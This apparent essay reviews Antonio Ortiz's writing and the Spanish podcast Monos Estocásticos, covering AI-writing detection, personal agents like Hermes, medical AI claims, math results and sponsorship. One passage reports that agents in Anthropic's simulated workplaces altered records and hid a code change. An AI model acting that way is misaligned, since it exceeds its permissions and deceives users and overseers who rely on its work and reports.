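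In *La sospecha permanente* Ortiz tries to identify AI writing without a watermark detector. He thinks a Spanish columnist used Claude for several pieces, "al menos en una proporción importante" (at least to a significant extent). He began to suspect this when he read a column a friend had shared. He does not name the newspaper or the writer in the opening, which is prudent given his initial evidence.

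The suspicion is plausible. Semafor, an American news site, ran a month of guest columns from *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* through Pangram, a commercial detector that itself uses AI. Pangram labelled 10 of the 310 columns as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI-generated, or about one column in six overall, according to the summary in beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026). At a similar rate, a Spanish newspaper would publish such pieces every week.

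The count depends on the detector's accuracy. If Pangram wrongly labelled 1% of human columns as mostly AI, about three of the ten would be false alarms; at 0.1%, probably none would be. A small error rate is good enough for estimating how common AI writing is, but much less reassuring to an individual columnist accused of using AI.

Ortiz's own ability to spot AI writing is harder to assess. He uses these tools constantly and reads a lot of their prose, so he may well recognise Claude's habits better than most editors do. But a reader who judges by style rarely finds out whether he was right. He never hears about the pieces that fooled him, and a writer wrongly suspected of using Claude has no easy way to prove otherwise. Several suspicious columns by the same person are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people repeat their own mannerisms, such as a fondness for neat contrasts.

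A comparison with what the columnist published before ChatGPT would be better evidence. A sudden change in style would be hard to explain away, while an unchanged style would more or less clear the writer. Drafts with their editing history would be better still, though only the columnist or the newspaper could provide them.

UNU's article on watermarks contains a more obvious clue. The sentence "This is where your draft understated the case" appears in the middle of it and makes no sense to an ordinary reader. It is probably left over from a chatbot's answer to whoever was preparing the article, although a human editor could have written it. A stray remark like this is much stronger evidence than a general impression of style, but it does not show how much of the article a machine wrote.

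Anthropic's detector would not settle Ortiz's case either. A newspaper could apply for access and test the columns. A positive result would show that Claude had probably processed them, but Ortiz's claim is about who wrote them. The columnist could answer that Claude had only polished a finished draft or translated it from Catalan, and the result would be equally consistent with that explanation.

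Another possible defence, that Claude merely put the columnist's own opinions into words, might be enough for a company report. But in a newspaper column the wording is a large part of what the reader pays for, and a writer who was comfortable with the arrangement could mention it. Axios reports that Substack, where Ortiz publishes, has built Pangram's detection tools into its platform. Newsletter writers may therefore soon face the same suspicion.

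### Handing tasks to an agent

Five days later Ortiz wrote about his own use of AI in *Alguien tiene que tener la culpa*. He begins by saying how much he identified with someone called Andrew Bird, who delegates to the agent OpenClaw much as Ortiz does to Hermes.

OpenClaw made this kind of personal agent popular. Nous Research, a New York laboratory, launched an open-source rival, Hermes Agent, in February 2026. According to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, Hermes has overtaken OpenClaw in a ranking of agents by daily token use from OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many AI models. Some users complain that Hermes uses more tokens than it should, so part of its lead may come from waste. Its appeal is that it can define new skills for itself and improve them with use.

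Ortiz's title means "Someone has to be to blame", but his opening is about delegation and does not blame anyone. Who is to blame is a real question for Hermes users, because each party involved can blame the others if something goes wrong. Nous Research wrote the agent, another company may have trained its language model, and the user chose the task and decided which accounts and files the agent could access.

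Responsibility is fairly easy to assign when Hermes selects articles, which is much of what it does for Ortiz. A poor recommendation does little harm, and Ortiz can read each piece before he passes it on. If he doesn't, he is responsible for the mistake, just as an editor is responsible for an assistant's work.

It becomes harder when an agent sends messages or changes records, because a user who checks every step saves little time. In Anthropic's simulated workplaces, some agents altered records and hid a change to the code, which an ordinary user would be unlikely to foresee or notice. It would be unfair to put all the blame on the user, because the developer has much more opportunity to find such behaviour in tests and warn people about it. The user still decides how much access to give, and it is sensible to let an agent read a mailbox well before letting it send messages from it.

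This essay is in some tension with the one about the columnist. Ortiz objects to a writer who may have let Claude do much of the writing, while an agent does much of his own selecting. The obvious difference is that he tells his readers. Selection is background work for an Error500 essay, but it is most of what the author contributes to a reading digest such as Causas y Azares. Ortiz does not say in the opening whether Hermes helps choose the digest's links.

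## The podcast Monos Estocásticos and its treatment of AI hype

On Monos Estocásticos, Ortiz covers many of the same subjects as in Error500, but with more jokes and a co-host, Matías S. Zavia, who can disagree with him. Zavia opened the 7 May 2026 episode by sympathising with the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI for having to decide whether Musk or Sam Altman was the bigger *vendehúmos*, a Spanish word for someone who sells hype (literally "smoke seller").

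### How an episode is built

monos estocásticos' *ChatGPT vuelve a ser mejor que Claude* (2026) is a typical episode. Zavia begins by welcoming listeners to the favourite podcast of somebody topical, in this case the jurors. In other weeks it has been lovers of Cruzcampo beer and the footballer Marcos Llorente. Then comes a comic story, such as Ortiz's account of his daughter proposing that the family make TikTok videos in which they would have to look happy.

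Ortiz then opened the news segment with South Korea, where chatbots keep lonely old people company and remind them to see the doctor. His first instinct was to disapprove, but a New York Times report changed his mind. He concluded that care from family or neighbours would be better but is often hard to arrange, and that a chatbot is better than nothing. The hosts then discussed the Musk trial, medicine and OpenAI's work tool Codex, and finished with a song about the week's stories.

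Some episodes include an interview. In autumn 2025 the hosts spoke to Joaquín Cuenca, chief executive of the image company Freepik, according to the episode list on Rephonic.

The best-known recurring segment is "Puerta grande o enfermería" (main gate or infirmary). A triumphant bullfighter is carried out through the main gate, and a gored one goes to the infirmary. Spaniards use the phrase for any all-or-nothing gamble, and Ortiz and Zavia use it to judge odd stories. In May they discussed a New York baker who had put up a poster of a screenshot in which ChatGPT named her mochi doughnut the best in the city. Ortiz said one would need to see the rest of the conversation, since chatbots flatter their users, but he still sent her out through the main gate. Altman went to the infirmary for not giving GPT-5.5 the party it had helped to plan.

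### Monkeys and parrots

The podcast's name plays on "stochastic parrot", a term critics use for a language model that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the term in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). In the podcast's own description, which Pod Engine reproduces, the hosts apply the definition to themselves, promising to do all that stochastic monkeys can do, which is to "coser secuencias de formas lingüísticas" (stitch together sequences of linguistic forms) from their vast training data, according to probabilities.

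This is close to a translation, but the hosts leave out the end of the original definition, where Bender and colleagues wrote that the model works "without any reference to meaning", a phrase central to their argument. They hold that meaning involves both the world that words refer to and what a speaker wants to communicate, and that text alone supplies neither. People reading a fluent answer supply the meaning themselves, and may then trust the machine too much.

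One objection to the parrot argument is that predicting text well may require a model to represent what the text is about. Another is that post-training can reward correct answers as well as plausible ones. New mathematics is the hardest case for the critics to explain. The Monos Estocásticos episode of 26 November 2026 covered the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic working with Claude. Nobody had written that proof before, so Claude could not have repeated it. A defender of the parrot argument could reply that a formal proof is valid because of its form alone, and that form is what critics already accept language models can handle. The claim that models lack meaning would then survive, but it would no longer be a reason to expect them to fail at difficult intellectual work.

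The hosts do not treat their joke as a theory of AI. In May, Zavia said he always treats language models as tools and never attributes human qualities to them, though he enjoys feeling that his agents are his employees. Ortiz wanted to try the animated pets in Codex.

### Whether AI had hit a wall

In November 2024 the hosts asked whether AI had hit a wall and whether Ilya Sutskever had stopped believing in scaling, the approach of improving models by making them larger and training them with more data and computing power. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had been one of the most influential supporters of scaling.

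He had told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off, and leaks suggested the same was happening at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* accepted this but pointed out that pretraining is only one part of developing a model. There was therefore reason to doubt scaling, but not necessarily AI progress as a whole.

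Sutskever himself did not expect AI to stall. In December 2024 he predicted a major change, with reasoning making AI far less predictable (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). A year later he described a move from an age of scaling to an age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*. The post also criticizes his 2024 conference talk for assuming that an artificial neuron computes the same thing as a biological one. His change of mind would have been weak evidence that AI progress in general had stalled in any case.

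Later results showed that AI had not hit a wall in 2024. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a case in which the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, "blow up". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that this resolved one of the six prize problems still open. The Riemann proof followed in November. These results do not show how much of the progress came from larger pretraining runs, because developers had also improved post-training and learned to run many agents at once. Ortiz and Zavia returned to the subject two years after the wall episode, with a chapter on reinforcement learning and why models keep improving.

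### Musk's lawsuit and the emergency room

In the episode of 7 May 2026, the hosts were sceptical of both sides in the Musk case. Musk claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had taken his donations for a non-profit and turned it into a business that made them rich. Zavia doubted that a jury would believe Musk had been deceived, given emails in which he sought 55% of OpenAI and a merger with Tesla. But the hosts also read out embarrassing passages from Brockman's diary, including one about making a billion dollars. Musk testified that his company had partly built early versions of Grok by "distilling" OpenAI's models, which the hosts explained means training one model on another's answers.

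The medical segment was more hopeful, and Ortiz introduced it as good news. He said Harvard researchers had found that OpenAI's o1 model correctly diagnosed 67% of emergency patients from their records and a few sentences by a nurse, compared with 50–55% for doctors.

He did not say how many patients or doctors were involved, or how close a diagnosis had to be to count as correct. If there were 80 patients, a gap of 12 points would be about ten people. The hosts also used "diagnosis" and "triage" almost interchangeably, although triage means sorting patients by urgency. A model could diagnose more patients correctly than a doctor and still be worse at identifying those who need urgent care.

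Ortiz himself said that the model could not examine anyone physically, and that people were wrong to draw conclusions from a single study when medicine needed many more clinical trials. Yet he had just done something similar by arguing that, because the study tested o1, an old model, newer ones must have an even greater advantage over doctors. That is a reasonable guess, but it goes beyond the study's results.

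Zavia's own evidence was weaker. His wife had a stomach virus and there were 25 people ahead of her in the emergency department, so he consulted the paid version of ChatGPT. It recommended sips of rehydration fluid and a trip to hospital if she got worse, and by morning she felt much better. Ortiz joked in reply that he had got over a virus on doughnuts and Coca-Cola Zero. His point was scientifically fair, since most people recover from a stomach virus whatever they do.

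The hosts then praised a Mayo Clinic system that finds pancreatic cancer on scans up to three years earlier than doctors do now. They did not discuss false alarms, which matter especially with a rare disease. If one scan in 1,000 showed an early tumour and the software wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy ones, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every real cancer.

Their most useful disagreement was about how patients should use AI. Ortiz described a traffic-light scheme by Adam Rodman, a doctor he had heard about through the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*. General questions before an appointment are green. Discussing symptoms or test results is amber, and acceptable if a doctor then checks the answer. Decisions about life-saving treatment or cancer drug doses are red. Zavia agreed about red, but said of the amber rule "este tío no sabe cómo funciona el mundo" (this guy doesn't know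 how the world works). He said a patient who mentions ChatGPT will spend the five-minute appointment listening to a sermon, and would do better to say the information came from a relative. Ortiz thought some doctors distrust AI because they have only used the free version, but ended by advising listeners to consult a doctor.

The closing song includes none of these reservations. Its chorus begins "La IA te cura" (AI cures you) and repeats the 67% figure as proof that the machine is better than a human.

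### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the Monos Estocásticos episode of 29 October 2026, *¿P = NP?*, the hosts took on a harder subject, promising "complejidad algorítmica para todos los públicos" (algorithmic complexity for all audiences). OpenAI had just refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had stood for 27 years. Parolari (2026) reported in *OpenAI y Anthropic aseguran haber derribado una hipótesis matemática* that Anthropic had refuted it too.

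The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. It is like planning a dinner under many conditions, each involving up to three yes-or-no choices, such as "invite Ana, or invite Luis, or leave out Marta". The task is to find a guest list that meets every condition, or show that none exists. Trying every list takes exponential time, because each extra possible guest doubles the number of lists. Cleverer methods reduce the work, but according to the hypothesis, with any algorithm each extra guest would still multiply it by at least some fixed factor above one, so the growth would remain exponential.

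The new algorithms avoid that growth because they run in subexponential time, though this can still be very long. The middle column below illustrates subexponential growth with a simple formula, not the running time of either company's algorithm.

| Guests (n) | Exponential, 2ⁿ steps | Subexponential, 2 to the power √n | Polynomial, n³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 1,000 | 1 million |
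| 10,000 | about 10³⁰¹⁰ | about 10³⁰ | 1 trillion |

P versus NP is about the last column. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A completed guest list is easy to check, so 3-SAT is in NP. It is also one of the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would give one for every other problem in NP and prove that P = NP.

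A subexponential method is not enough to prove P = NP, which requires a polynomial one, and it does not prove P ≠ NP either, because it does not rule out a polynomial method. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so it could be refuted without settling whether P = NP. *P versus NP* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, still treated the question as open on 17 November.

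The refutation undermines many computer science results that relied on the hypothesis to show that other problems were hard. It has less to do with everyday security than the title might suggest. Mathematicians have had subexponential methods for factoring large numbers for decades, and encryption based on factoring has survived by using longer keys.

### Titles and show notes

The October title combines the question about P and NP with a joke about taking up smoking, a reference to a story about researchers who smoke because they have faith in advanced AI. The title states as fact that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, while the hosts more cautiously attribute the claim to OpenAI in their notes. The title was right. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof.

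Other episodes also have titles more sensational than their contents. In a November title, "una IA" (an AI) proves the Riemann hypothesis, but the notes credit Alpöge working with Claude. The 3 December title promised a key cryptographic advance, and the episode's song was called "Se ha roto el cifrado" (Encryption has been broken), but one chapter was about why there was no reason to panic. Ortiz complained in his blackmail essay that most people read only the headline. If so, the podcast's joking titles could mislead people who don't listen.

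The notes can also be wrong. Those for 3 December refer to a 14-day pause in training Anthropic's next model, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had announced a delay of at least six weeks. The 14 days are a separate waiting period before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

In May the hosts asked whether Chinese models were really only four to eight months behind the best or just looked good in tests, and they left the debate for another week. In October they discussed why Chinese models score lower on closed benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

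### Sponsors

The hosts usually name their sponsors, either on air or in the episode notes. In May they introduced the investment firm Indexa Capital as a sponsor and said they both used it. They praised its low fees, mentioned that investments sometimes lose money, and offered listeners a promotion on their first €15,000. The advertisement was easy to recognise, though the hosts discussed it in the same friendly way as the news. Later in the episode, while discussing Amazon's AI-generated podcasts about products, Ortiz said that text informs but voice persuades.

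The training company Founderz sponsored the November 2024 episode and still had a named chapter in an episode about a year later. The November 2024 episode also included an interview with a Microsoft employee. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI and sells AI products, so its employee had a commercial interest in the subject, but the interview is not evidence that anyone paid for it.

Recent notes list sponsors under the heading "Nuestros patrocinadores" (our sponsors). Most of them, including a mattress maker and a ham shop, have nothing to do with AI, but Nvidia is an exception. On 3 December the list included a section made with Nvidia about running free AI models on one's own graphics cards, Nvidia's best-known product. A week earlier the hosts had discussed Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive and the company's rivalry with Anthropic. Nvidia was not on that week's list,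 and nothing in the notes suggests that it influenced the discussion.
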